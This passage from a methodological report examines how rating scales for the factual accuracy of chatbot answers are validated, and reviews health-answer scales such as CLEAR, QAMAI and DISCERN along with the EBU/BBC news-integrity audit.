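If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, the total varies more and alpha approaches 1. When all items have the same variance and an average correlation of *r*, the formula becomes *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is the Spearman–Brown formula again. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.87, which Müller and colleagues reported for their ten-item questionnaire. Thirty items with an average correlation of 0.2 have an alpha of 0.88, so a long form can have a high alpha even when its items are weakly correlated.

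The formula for alpha doesn't depend on whether the chatbot's answers are true. If someone changes 1851 to 1861 in an answer about Bilharz, readers who don't check the date will fill in the questionnaire the same way, so alpha won't change.

Cronbach and Meehl warn that "High internal consistency may lower validity." Ten slightly different questions about how certain an answer sounds would have an excellent alpha, but they would measure only confidence. High correlations between items are good evidence only if there is a reason to expect them. For example, accuracy and completeness can differ widely in the same answer, so a form that covers both shouldn't need a high alpha.

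### Comparing grades with claim-by-claim checks

Scores for factual reliability can be compared with outside evidence, because someone can look up when Bilharz discovered the worm. Psychologists often have no trustworthy outside measure for their scores. One team can split each answer into claims, check them all, settle any disagreements, and record which errors affect the direct answer. A second team grades the whole answers in the usual way without seeing the first team's work. The teams also need to search for evidence separately, or the same outdated article could mislead both.

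Suppose the claim checks on 200 answers find that the direct answer is at least partly wrong in 40. The raters give a 0 or a 1 to 32 of these, and also to 8 of the other 160. They catch 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly fail 5% of the right ones. Overall agreement with the claim checks is 92%, even though the raters miss one in five wrong answers.

The developer can also compare the grades with the share of claims that are true. The two should correlate, but not perfectly, because the illustrative scale gives more weight to important errors. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about intelligence tests. Test developers expect older children to do better, but a question that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect.

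Alaa and colleagues made this kind of comparison on MedQA, a popular benchmark of US medical licensing questions. They matched each question with ten hospital cases that depended on the same drug or diagnosis, and tested seven language models on both. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. Across the seven models, the two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated.

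They also calculated how often a model was right about real cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. For GPT-4 this was 29%, almost the same as its 28% for all the cases, so a correct exam answer was very little help in predicting whether it would be right about a real case. The experiment was only a proof of concept. Seven models are too few for a precise correlation, GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, and an exam question and a hospital case with the same diagnosis aren't necessarily equally hard. But it shows how a test that looks relevant can fail to predict performance on the task it stands for.

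### Planting errors of known importance

Comparing grades with claim checks tests a scale only on the errors that chatbots happen to make, so the scale's developer can also run an experiment with planted errors. In one design, the developer takes 30 answers that experts have confirmed as fully correct and writes four faulty versions of each, one for every lower grade. Each rater sees only one version of any answer and doesn't know which answers contain planted errors. The results below are invented.

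| Version | Intended grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4 | 3.9 |
| Minor error | 3 | 3.2 |
| Material error in a supporting claim | 2 | 3.1 |
| Direct answer partly wrong | 1 | 1.2 |
| Direct answer wrong | 0 | 0.3 |

The averages fall in the right order, but the scale failed an important part of the test because raters hardly distinguished minor errors from material ones. Comparing the two versions of each answer would make this clearer. The version with the material error might get a lower grade than the version with the minor error for 11 of the 30 answers, a higher grade for 9, and the same grade for 10, which is close to what chance would produce.

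According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction can mean that the measure is bad, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. In this case, the description of level 2 may be too vague, the "material" errors may not have been material, or the raters may not have had time to find them. Having a separate group of experts judge the importance of each planted error beforehand makes it less likely that the errors were immaterial.

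Without the unchanged answers, a rater who gave every text a low grade would seem good at finding errors. The hidden tests in *DeepFact* had this weakness because most of them contained errors.

The developer can also pair one text with two questions. A wrong year for Bilharz's discovery is a minor error if the question is about the disease but a decisive one if it is about the date. If raters give both pairings a 3, they are probably judging the text without considering the question.

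### Changing the style but not the facts

The opposite experiment keeps every claim the same and changes only the style, so the grades shouldn't change. Messick calls variation from an unrelated source "construct-irrelevant variance". There is a realistic risk that style will affect the grades, because the caregivers' satisfaction depended on readability and style almost as much as on perceived accuracy.

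A correlation between grades and length in ordinary answers wouldn't show that length biases the grades. Longer answers contain more claims and therefore more chances for error, so they might deserve different grades. The study of caregivers can't show whether style biases the grades either, because the answers GPT-4o wrote in four styles also varied in content.

It's surprisingly easy to change the facts by accident:

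| Feature | Safe change | Change that could affect the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Add awkward phrasing and spelling mistakes | Garble a name or number |
| Length | Repeat a point in other words | Add an example that contains new claims |
| Confidence | Add "I think" or "certainly" | Add "studies have proved" |
| Citations | Add a real source that supports the claim | Add an invented or irrelevant source |

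The test should include false answers as well as true ones. In this invented example, polishing the text barely affects the grades of correct answers, which are already near the top of the scale, but raises the grades of answers with a material error by 0.7.

| | Plain text | Polished text |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Material error | 2.1 | 2.8 |

A developer who tested only correct answers would have missed the effect that matters most, which is that good writing can hide errors.

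A statistically nonsignificant difference doesn't show that style has no effect, because a small study can easily miss one. It's better to decide in advance how large a shift would matter. If the smallest shift that matters is 0.2 of a level, the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose polishing raises the grades of 60 answers by 0.05 on average, and the grade differences between the two versions have a standard deviation of 0.8. The interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so a shift that matters is still possible. With 240 answers and the same average and standard deviation, it would run from −0.05 to 0.15, and the scale would pass.

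### Does the evidence transfer?

A scale that passes all these tests may still fail with other raters or other answers. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5, How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues found this with a 12-item questionnaire about AI literacy, meaning how well people understand and use AI. Its developers had published evidence of its validity, and it was by far the most cited validated questionnaire on the subject.

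Tolsdorf and colleagues gave the 12-item questionnaire to 122 Americans before a study of chatbots. Of the 66 pairs of items, 47 had correlations weaker than 0.3. The items didn't form the groups that the developers had reported, and the researchers discarded the questionnaire. A questionnaire about trust in computers did better, but its items formed three groups instead of the original four.

This sample shows that citing an earlier validation study isn't enough to establish that a questionnaire works. But it was one fairly small sample, and it doesn't show why the results differed or that the questionnaire never works.

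A new subject can change what counts as a material error on a factual reliability scale. A wrong date is usually minor in an answer about treating a disease but may be material in one about a legal deadline. Raters who can judge the importance of an error in medicine may not be able to do so in law.

When a scale is used in a new language, the sources differ and translated words such as "material" may lose their intended meaning. Huang, Cecil and colleagues had GPT-4o translate their survey into Spanish, a medical professional review it, and another model translate it back into English. They also repeated their analysis with only the 151 people who had used the English form, and the same qualities predicted satisfaction, so the results didn't depend on the 40 people who had used the Spanish form. Showing that the Spanish form works equally well would take a separate analysis with more Spanish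 speakers.

New chatbots' errors may be rarer and harder to notice, so the planted errors should resemble the mistakes that current models make. Before each new use, the developer can repeat the claim checks, the planted-error test and the style test on a modest sample. The experts may not need to rate the rules again if only the chatbot has changed.

### Choosing a pass mark

A pass mark is the lowest grade that someone will accept for a particular use. Choosing one requires a comparison of two costs, that of accepting a bad answer and that of rejecting a good one. If *p* is the probability that an answer with a given grade is bad, accepting it is the cheaper choice when:

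*p* < cost of rejecting a good answer / (cost of rejecting a good answer + cost of accepting a bad one)

Suppose "bad" means that an answer contains a material error, and claim checks on 1,000 graded answers produce these results:

| Grade | Answers | Bad answers | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 3 | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| 2 | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| 1 | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| 0 | 60 | 57 | 95% |

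An editor might decide that publishing a bad answer is five times as costly as discarding a good one. The limit is then 1/6, or about 17%, so answers with a 3 are acceptable. If a bad answer is 20 times as costly, as it might be for advice about drug doses, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%, and only a 4 is good enough. Counting a discarded good answer as 1 unit, the total costs are:

| Pass mark | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Cost if bad answers cost 5 | Cost if bad answers cost 20 |
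|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 276 | 326 | 476 |
| 3 | 30 | 46 | 196 | 646 |
| 2 | 114 | 10 | 580 | 2,290 |

Analysis of the grades cannot determine how much weight to give the consequences. The people responsible for the use should decide this before they see how many of each chatbot's answers would pass.

The best pass mark also depends on how common bad answers are. In this sample, 23% of the answers are bad. If the editor switches to a chatbot with 50% bad answers, and the raters recognize them just as well as before, 22% of the answers rated 3 will be bad instead of 8%. That is above the 17% limit, so the editor will have to raise the pass mark to 4, although neither the scale nor the raters have changed.

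## How well have published chatbot rating scales been validated?

Developers of chatbot rating scales usually show that the scores are consistent, but they rarely check whether answers with high scores are true. Of four scales made for chatbots, CLEAR came closest to such a check, but its developers used only eight short statements.

### Two early scales for health answers

*Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023) introduced CLEAR, which stands for completeness, lack of false information, evidence, appropriateness (whether the text is clear, concise and easy to understand) and relevance. Raters score an answer on each quality from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). A total of 5–11 is "poor", 12–18 is "average" and 19–25 is "very good", though the developers call these divisions arbitrary.

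In the pilot, 32 health professionals scored eight statements, some of which contained deliberate errors. The table shows four of the statements, shortened, with their average scores.

| Statement | Accuracy | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination protects children from serious infectious diseases | 4.06 | 4.09 | 20.6 |
| Lifestyle changes can prevent type 2 diabetes | 3.13 | 3.31 | 16.1 |
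| High blood pressure is common, and eating a lot of cinnamon cures it | 1.25 | 1.50 | 6.8 |
| Smoking is completely harmless | 1.03 | 1.44 | 6.0 |

The total scores clearly separated true statements from false ones, which is more evidence of validity than most scales have. But the errors in the false statements were so blatant that any health professional would notice them, and chatbots' errors are usually harder to spot.

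The statement about smoking is very easy to understand, yet it scored only 1.44 for clarity. This looks like a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the scores for separate qualities. An obvious error then lowers every score, but if a rater misses the error, a good impression could raise every score, including the one for accuracy.

Two of the developers then scored four chatbots' answers to five questions. Nineteen of the 20 answers had an average accuracy score of 5, so the test provided little evidence of whether the scale detects errors. Kappa was 0.88 for ChatGPT-3.5, 0.78 for ChatGPT-4, 0.75 for Google's Bard and 0.35 for Microsoft's Bing.

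The published averages and kappas imply that the raters gave identical scores 22 times out of 25 for Bing and 23 times out of 25 for ChatGPT-3.5. Bing's kappa was lower largely because almost all of its scores were 5s, so the agreement expected by chance was 82%, compared with 36% for ChatGPT-3.5.

About five months later, Vaira, Lechien and colleagues (2024) published QAMAI in *Validation of the Quality Analysis of Medical Artificial Intelligence (QAMAI) tool*. They adapted it from a form for judging health websites and videos. Raters mark from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that an answer is accurate, clear, relevant, complete, well sourced and useful. The total runs from 6 to 30, with 18–23 labeled "good", 24–29 "very good" and 30 "excellent".

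In a test of the scale, 27 head and neck surgeons rated 30 answers that ChatGPT-4 wrote in May 2023. They could skip subjects outside their knowledge, and they made 792 assessments. Cronbach's alpha was 0.837, and a factor analysis found a single factor that explained 51.1% of the variance in the six scores.

Vaira and colleagues call the single factor behind their scale's six scores the quality of the information, and present it as evidence of validity. For a measure of factual reliability, a single factor would be a warning sign, because it suggests that raters hardly separated accuracy from clarity. The factor was also most closely related to usefulness, which had a loading of 0.856 (a loading shows how closely an item follows the factor), compared with 0.743 for accuracy and only 0.449 for sources. Some of this pattern may come from the surgeons who did the rating, since all six scores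 fall together when a surgeon scores everything low.

### What does an ICC of 0.983 describe?

Vaira and colleagues reported an "average ICC" of 0.983 for agreement between the surgeons, which they interpreted as excellent reliability. This figure describes the reliability of the whole panel's average score, not of a single surgeon's score.

The reported *F* value of 68.3 confirms this. *F* is the spread of the answers' averages divided by the remaining variation (MSB/MSE), and the ICC for consistency of an average of many raters is 1 − 1/*F*. This gives 0.985, almost exactly the published figure.

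The Spearman–Brown formula also works in reverse. If the average of 27 raters has an ICC of 0.983, the ICC for one rater is:

0.983 / (27 − 26 × 0.983) = 0.68

For a single surgeon, the published 95% confidence interval of 0.973 to 0.991 becomes roughly 0.57 to 0.80. The estimate would be somewhat higher if the software left out surgeons who skipped an answer, because fewer than 27 would then have contributed to the average. By Vaira and colleagues' labels, 0.68 is "moderate", which is respectable for an unaided rater, but someone who plans to use one surgeon shouldn't expect 0.98.

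The surgeons rated the answers again ten days later, and the two sets of totals correlated at 0.876. The answers therefore kept much the same order, but not necessarily the same scores.

Nobody compared the accuracy scores with a check of the answers' claims. The study's data were well suited to a related test, because 30.6% of the sources ChatGPT cited didn't exist. If the item on sources works, answers with more invented sources should score lower on it, but Vaira and colleagues don't report this comparison.

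The chatbots in both early studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use QAMAI. *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education* (Hang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used it to rate 90 answers from Doubao, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and ChatGPT-5.5 Instant. The study scored each item from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 5, so the lowest possible total was 0 instead of 6, and the original labels no longer fit.

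Hang and colleagues reported a single-rater ICC of 0.849. Their two raters had practiced together on ten answers, which may explain why they agreed more closely than the surgeons did, although the subject and the chatbots also differed. The study used QAMAI and several older health forms, but not CLEAR.

### Rating the whole chatbot

*Chatbot Rating Scale (CHARS)* presents a scale for rating a chatbot as a whole rather than its individual answers. Experts, students and users developed its 25 items through a Delphi process, in which a panel gives its views over several rounds. Then 979 people, including health professionals, researchers and ordinary users, rated 36 health and mental health chatbots.

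The items formed three factors: interactive user experience, design and functionality. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.88 and 0.90 for each factor, and the intraclass correlation coefficients were between 0.88 and 0.98.

CHARS has by far the largest panel of the four scales, but accuracy is not one of its factors. With more raters, a scale can measure people's experience of a chatbot more precisely, but not whether the chatbot's answers are true. A rating of the whole chatbot also can't identify which answer was wrong.

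The ICCs might again be much lower for a single rater. If each person rated one chatbot, there were about 27 raters per chatbot. If the published ICCs are for the average of such a group, they correspond to single-rater values of about 0.21 to 0.65. The difference would matter a lot to a hospital that relies on one reviewer, but little to one that compares chatbots by their average ratings.

The developers suggest testing whether CHARS ratings predict user engagement. This is a sensible test for a measure of user experience, but a positive result wouldn't be evidence of factual reliability, since people may happily keep using a chatbot that misinforms them. CHARS could still be useful in studying factual reliability, for example to test whether people are more likely to believe false answers from a well-designed chatbot.

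### The System Hallucination Scale

Müller and colleagues designed their questionnaire to measure perceived reliability. After a conversation with a chatbot, the user rates ten statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements, paraphrased in the table, come in pairs, one favorable and one unfavorable.

| Subject | Favorable statement | Unfavorable statement |
|---|---|---|
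| Accuracy | The response was factually reliable | The chatbot often gave false or invented information |
| Sources | I could easily find and check the sources | Sources were often missing or invented, and I couldn't easily tell which were real |
| Logic | The reasoning was well structured and based on facts | The reasoning had unfounded or illogical steps |
| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognize | The chatbot presented false information confidently and misleadingly |
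| Guidance | I could get more accurate answers when I needed them | The chatbot ignored my instructions and kept giving false information |

If *p* is the rating of the favorable statement and *n* the rating of the unfavorable one, the score for the pair is:

*s* = (*p* − *n*) / 4

The overall score is the average of the scores for the five pairs and ranges from −1 to +1. For example, a user who agrees that the response was reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot often gave false information (−2) gives the chatbot (1 + 2)/4, or 0.75, for accuracy. If the user rated the two statements consistently, (*p* + *n*)/4 should be close to 0, where *p* is the rating of the positive statement and *n* the rating of the negative one.

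The deceptiveness pair causes a problem when there is nothing false to recognize. A user who noticed no errors might choose 0 for "false information was easy to recognize" and −2 for the unfavorable statement. The score would be only 0.5 and the consistency figure −0.5, outside the ±0.25 range that the developers consider consistent. A chatbot with obvious errors could get +2 on the favorable statement, a better rating than a chatbot with no errors.

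This pair had the lowest average score in the validation study (0.09, compared with 0.34 for accuracy) and the lowest share of consistent ratings (61%). Müller and colleagues suggest that users find it especially hard to judge whether a confident falsehood is recognizable. The wording of the statements could be another reason.

### Provoking errors without checking the answers

In the validation study, 193 adults with no professional experience of AI development each talked to two of five chatbots for 15 minutes apiece while trained students supervised. They filled in the questionnaire after each conversation, which produced 386 evaluations.

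Each conversation had to include at least three questions on subjects the participant knew or could easily check, and at least three trick prompts. One participant told a chatbot that the Earth is a cube. Another asked about a fictional chemist's career and requested quotations from peer-reviewed articles that criticized his work. A good chatbot should point out the false premise.

Müller and colleagues used trick prompts to provoke errors so that the scores would vary. If most conversations had gone well, nearly all the scores would have been high, and Cronbach's alpha would have been uninformative about the questionnaire. They acknowledge that the trick prompts probably made the alpha of .87 higher than it would be in ordinary use, and the average scores don't represent ordinary use either.

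The researchers missed an opportunity by not establishing ground truth, because many of the prompts had a known right answer. With a record of each conversation, experts could have counted the false claims and compared the counts with the users' scores.

Müller and colleagues propose to validate the scale in a study of at least 200 conversations. They predict a correlation of at least 0.40 between the overall score and the share of claims that are true. They say the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.20.

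Naming a result that would count against the scale is good practice, and unusual among these scales, but a correlation of 0.20 is a low threshold. At that level, the truth of the claims would account for only 4% of the variation in scores, so the questionnaire could pass and still be almost useless for finding inaccurate answers.

### Does agreement matter for an impression?

Each conversation in the study had one rating, from the person who took part. Müller and colleagues argue that agreement between raters isn't a meaningful property of their questionnaire, because a second person who reads the conversation can give their own impression but can't correct the first person's. Developers of software usability questionnaires likewise report internal consistency but not agreement between raters.

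The argument is sound for one person's impression. Suppose a chatbot tells two people that Theodor Bilharz discovered the schistosomiasis worm in 1861. A historian of medicine notices that the year is wrong and gives a low score, while a tourist misses the error and gives a high one. Both scores can be good measures of perceived reliability, because the answer seemed unreliable to the historian and reliable to the tourist.

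The same two scores can't both be right about factual reliability, because the year is wrong no matter who is reading. A developer who wanted to measure truth would need to know how often raters disagree like this. The reason for not measuring agreement is therefore also a reason not to treat the score as a measure of truth. Müller and colleagues accept this, and say that a chatbot whose errors users can't detect will score highly on the questionnaire.

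Even when chatbots are compared by average score, differences between people matter. If impressions of the same conversation vary widely, a small group of users could easily rank the chatbots in the wrong order. To measure this variation, several people could read the same conversations and rate the items that don't depend on having taken part. Their scores wouldn't have to match, but the spread would help a researcher decide how many users to recruit.

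### Forms made for other health information

Researchers also rate chatbots with forms that predate them. DISCERN, from 1999, is for judging written information about treatment choices. The Global Quality Score (or Scale) is the five-point form that combines flow, coverage and usefulness in one grade.

Hang and colleagues used a short version of DISCERN that has five yes-or-no questions:

- Is the aim clear?
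- Are the sources reliable?
- Is the information balanced?
- Does it list further sources?
- Does it mention areas of uncertainty?

A rater can answer yes to all five questions on the short DISCERN even if the text contains a false claim. For example, a long answer about schistosomiasis might state its aim, cite a real World Health Organization page, discuss treatment fairly, recommend further reading and mention an open research question, but also say that rivers are safe to swim in. This answer could get 5 out of 5 on the short DISCERN, but it would get a 2 on the illustrative scale.

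The two-sentence answer that gets a 4 on the illustrative scale ("Parasitic worms cause it. People catch it when larvae in fresh water enter through the skin.") would probably get 2 out of 5 on DISCERN, so the two scales would rank the answers in opposite orders. This answer has a clear aim and isn't biased, but it has no sources, further reading or discussion of uncertainty.

DISCERN is still useful for its own purpose, because patients choosing a treatment need to know where the information comes from and what remains uncertain. The score becomes misleading when a researcher reports it as evidence of accuracy.

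### High agreement on what is easy to see

In *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two obstetricians graded four chatbots' answers to 20 common questions about postpartum depression, without knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. The single-rater ICC was 0.977 for the full DISCERN and 0.873 for the Global Quality Score. In the esophageal cancer study, the single-rater ICCs were 0.847 for the short DISCERN and 0.858 for the Global Quality Score.

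Averaging doesn't inflate these figures, but they are probably high partly because many of the things raters look for are easy to see, such as whether an answer lists further reading. It is harder to agree on whether an answer's claims are true, and the specialists who checked news claims for Wilde and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.39.

Raters in the postpartum study also used a third form, the *JAMA* benchmarks, named after the medical journal, to check each answer for an author, references, a date and a disclosure of interests. Three of the chatbots scored 0 out of 4 on every answer, and ChatGPT-5 averaged 0.3. The raters agreed perfectly (ICC = 1.000) that most of the answers had none of these features, but this agreement is not evidence of whether the answers were true.

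Yang and colleagues also gave the chatbots 200 multiple-choice questions about postpartum depression. The table compares the results with the average grades for the 20 written answers.

| Chatbot | Multiple choice, correct | DISCERN (maximum 75) | DISCERN label | Global Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 97.5% | 44.4 | Fair | 3.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.2% | 33.2 | Poor | 3.35 |
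| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 35.3 | Poor | 3.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.7% | 36.9 | Poor | 3.60 |

The chatbots answered most of the test questions correctly but scored poorly on DISCERN. This is what we would expect if missing sources and treatment details lower the score of otherwise accurate text. It isn't direct proof that DISCERN undervalues accurate answers, because a chatbot can pick the right option in a test and still make mistakes in a longer answer.

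The two forms also led to different verdicts on the same answers. Three chatbots were rated "poor" on DISCERN, but their Global Quality Scores fell between "fair" (3) and "good" (4).

Some of the low DISCERN scores may come from using the form outside its purpose, which is to judge information about treatment. Many of the 20 questions, such as "What is postpartum depression?", weren't about treatment. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the scores as a way to compare the chatbots, not as a definitive measure of each answer.

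### Could an inaccurate answer score well?

On several of these scales, an answer with the lowest possible mark for accuracy can still earn a good label if it gets the best possible marks for everything else, as in the table.

| Scale | Range | Highest score with the lowest mark for accuracy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAMAI | 6 to 30 | 26 | Very good |
| CLEAR | 5 to 25 | 21 | Very good |
| System Hallucination Scale | −1 to +1 | 0.6 | High perceived reliability |
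| Short DISCERN | 0 to 5 | 5 (no item on accuracy) | None |

On QAMAI, a completely inaccurate answer that is otherwise excellent scores 26, the same as an accurate answer that is excellent in everything except its sources, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell them apart. Publishing the accuracy score separately would solve this, as would capping the total when accuracy is low.

Such extreme combinations are probably rare, because a rater who knows an answer is false is unlikely to call it useful. In the CLEAR pilot, the false statements scored low on everything. Undetected errors are a more realistic danger. A rater who misses a wrong drug dose may give full marks for accuracy as well as clarity, so a separate accuracy score wouldn't help.

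Hang and colleagues' results don't show how often answers with errors receive high scores. They found factual inaccuracies in 6 of the 90 answers and hallucinations in 5, and an answer could have both. The median Global Quality Score was 4 out of 5, and at least three-quarters of the answers scored 4 or more. The published tables group the errors by type and subject, not by score, so the flawed answers could all be in the bottom quarter, or some could have scored 4 or higher.

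The researchers already have the errors and scores for the same 90 answers, so they would need no new ratings to check whether the answers with errors scored lower. Few answers had errors, so the result would be imprecise, but it would be better evidence of whether the scores reflect factual accuracy than another ICC.

### What 71 studies have in common

Most researchers don't rely on any of these scales alone. Yang, Ko and Woo's 2026 review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, covered 71 studies in which people judged health answers from language models. Of these, 24 used a five-point agreement or rating scale, and 23 used a scoring guide that the researchers had made up for the study. Only two used an established instrument alone, although some of the 14 that combined methods included one.

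The reviewers counted forms such as DISCERN as "validated", but the evidence for these forms comes from other kinds of health information. Even a study that uses a validated form may therefore have no evidence that the form works for chatbot answers.

Studies in this area also use "reliability" to cover many different qualities. Yang, Ko and Woo grouped the studies' criteria into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They classified 56 of the 71 studies as assessing accuracy in some form. Five didn't define their criteria, and the other ten assessed reliability without any criterion the reviewers classified as accuracy. Studies sometimes meant different things by the same term, such as "usefulness", which was closest to relevance in some studies and to completeness or clarity in others.

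The reviewers also collected the limitations that the studies themselves reported:

- Grades depended on the raters' subjective judgment, which was the most common complaint.
- There were too few raters.
- The raters came from too narrow a range of backgrounds.
- The studies had no standard criteria.
- Rating scales had weaknesses, such as neighboring levels that raters couldn't easily tell apart.
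- The questions covered too little or weren't representative.
- The test settings differed from real use.
- The results depended on how the researchers worded the prompts, which only one study mentioned.

The list is a useful guide to common problems but a poor measure of how often they occur, because it includes only the problems that researchers reported in their own studies. For example, 47 of the 71 studies had five raters or fewer, whether or not the researchers considered this a limitation. Yang, Ko and Woo didn't assess the quality of the studies, which is normal for a review that maps a field.

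They conclude that no single standard can adequately measure reliability in all of health care, because doctors and the public need different things from an answer. This is convincing for clarity and usefulness, since an explanation that suits a surgeon may confuse a patient. It's less convincing for factual reliability, because a wrong dose is wrong for both, although how much the error matters depends on the reader. The illustrative scale can use the same rules for both as long as raters know who asked the question.

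### Judging the studies themselves

*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (AQAT:RoB) is a checklist for spotting bias in chatbot studies. Its nine parts cover five areas: the questions, the reference answers, the chatbot's answers, the raters and the outcomes. For each part, the reader rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

A panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and two patient representatives, helped develop the tool. Four physicians then tried it on 16 randomly chosen studies, with two of them independently judging each one. The physicians had no standard training, so the test shows what new users might achieve.

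The physicians' agreement was 82.8%, with a kappa of 0.63. After comments from peer reviewers, the developers removed two areas, reporting and conflicts of interest. Agreement on the remaining areas was 86.1%, with a kappa of 0.70. The increase came from removing those two areas, not from the physicians becoming more consistent.

The overall kappa also combines very different values. Kappa was 0.86 for how researchers selected the questions, but only 0.30 for how they selected the chatbot's answers. These figures are very imprecise because they come from just 16 studies. Using the rough formula for the standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.30 is about −0.2 to 0.8. The developers call this part of the tool experimental. They also haven't compared its results with any outside standard, so there is some evidence that its users agree with each other but little that they correctly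 identify biased studies.

Even so, AQAT:RoB prompts readers to look for problems that a high ICC can hide. In the postpartum study, obstetricians rewrote popular searches as clearer questions, so "anxiety" became a question about whether a history of depression or anxiety raises the risk. A reader using the tool would have to consider whether patients type questions like these.

The part on outcomes is the most relevant to rating scales, because the reader has to judge whether the measures match the study's aim. If a study aims to find out whether a chatbot's answers are true but uses only DISCERN to measure this, the risk of bias should be "high", however well the raters agree.

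## How do newsrooms and fact-checkers grade chatbot answers?

Journalists who audit chatbots usually report a single percentage, such as 45% of answers with a serious problem or 35% that repeat a falsehood. The percentage depends heavily on which questions they asked and what they counted as a failure.

### The EBU and BBC study

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 chatbot answers in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the study, and the BBC led it. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, so the results are for models that are now well out of date.

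Every broadcaster asked the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added their own. The organizers chose the core questions from real searches and didn't try to provoke errors. Each prompt also asked the chatbot to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The published percentages cover only the 2,709 graded answers to core questions and leave out refusals.

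The journalists judged accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorializing, which means adding a point of view that the cited source doesn't contain. For accuracy, the EBU gave them four options:

- **No issues:** the answer is completely accurate.
- **Some issues:** it has minor inaccuracies that "would not materially mislead the reader".
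- **Significant issues:** it has significant inaccuracies that "could materially mislead the reader".
- **Don't know.**

These grades fit the illustrative scale quite well, with "no issues" as a 4, "some issues" as a 3, and "significant issues" covering 2, 1 and 0. Because the bottom grade is so broad, it doesn't show whether the direct answer was right. In May 2025, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. That answer has a significant issue and scores 0 on the illustrative scale. In an answer to the BBC about a man whose murder conviction a court had quashed, ChatGPT said that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but they had reopened it during the appeal. The BBC's journalist called this "materially inaccurate", which makes it a significant issue too, but on the illustrative scale an error in a supporting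 claim can't lower the grade below 2.

### What does the 45% count?

The headline of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives a misrepresentation rate of 45%, which is the share of answers with at least one significant issue of any kind. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Including answers with "some issues" raises the overall share from 45% to 81%.

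An answer without any direct link to a source automatically had a significant sourcing issue, even if all its claims were true. "Misrepresent" is a misleading word for this, though it may be a serious fault in a news service.

The report's appendix gives the number of answers at each grade, so accuracy can be assessed on its own. The last two columns below use only the general accuracy question.

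| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant accuracy issue | Any accuracy issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 51% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 46% |
| All four | 45% | 17% | 48% |

Gemini has by far the worst overall result (first column) but slightly the best result on accuracy (second column). Its poor overall result came from sourcing, where 72% of its answers had a significant issue. It loses its lead on accuracy when minor errors are counted, because more of its answers had them. The headline figures would mislead a reader who wants to know which chatbot made the fewest false claims.

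The overall figure for accuracy here is 17%, rather than the published 20%, because it excludes misquotations. Both figures are defensible measures of factual reliability, since a misquotation is a false claim about what somebody said.

The line between "some" and "significant" matters more. The journalists found some accuracy issues in 840 answers and significant ones in 464. If stricter journalists had moved a third of the 840 down a grade, the share with significant issues would have been 27% instead of 17%. The wording allows this, because almost any error *could* mislead somebody.

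Combining criteria raised the failure rate even more in a 2026 study by Forum AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

### How consistent were the journalists?

The 271 journalists who graded answers for the EBU didn't know which chatbot had written each one. They received written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues for each question. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the chatbot wrote it.

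Project teams at each broadcaster then checked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, to see whether the evidence was clear and the grade correct. They settled inconsistencies by comparing similar cases and, where necessary, asking the journalist. The central team also checked the data.

This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors. A journalist who wrongly marked an answer as having a significant error would probably hear about it, but one who overlooked a false date and chose "no issues" might not. The true rate of significant errors could therefore be higher than the published one.

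The study measured how often journalists found problems. The methodology appendix reports no independent second grading of the same answers and no agreement coefficient, so it's unclear how often two journalists would have found the same problems. Specialists agreed poorly about the truth of news claims in the work by Wilde and colleagues, so these journalists might not have agreed well either. They were also judging how chatbots treated their own employers' work, so they had expert knowledge of the sources but also a stake in the result.

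### Do the differences come from chatbots or raters?

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%.

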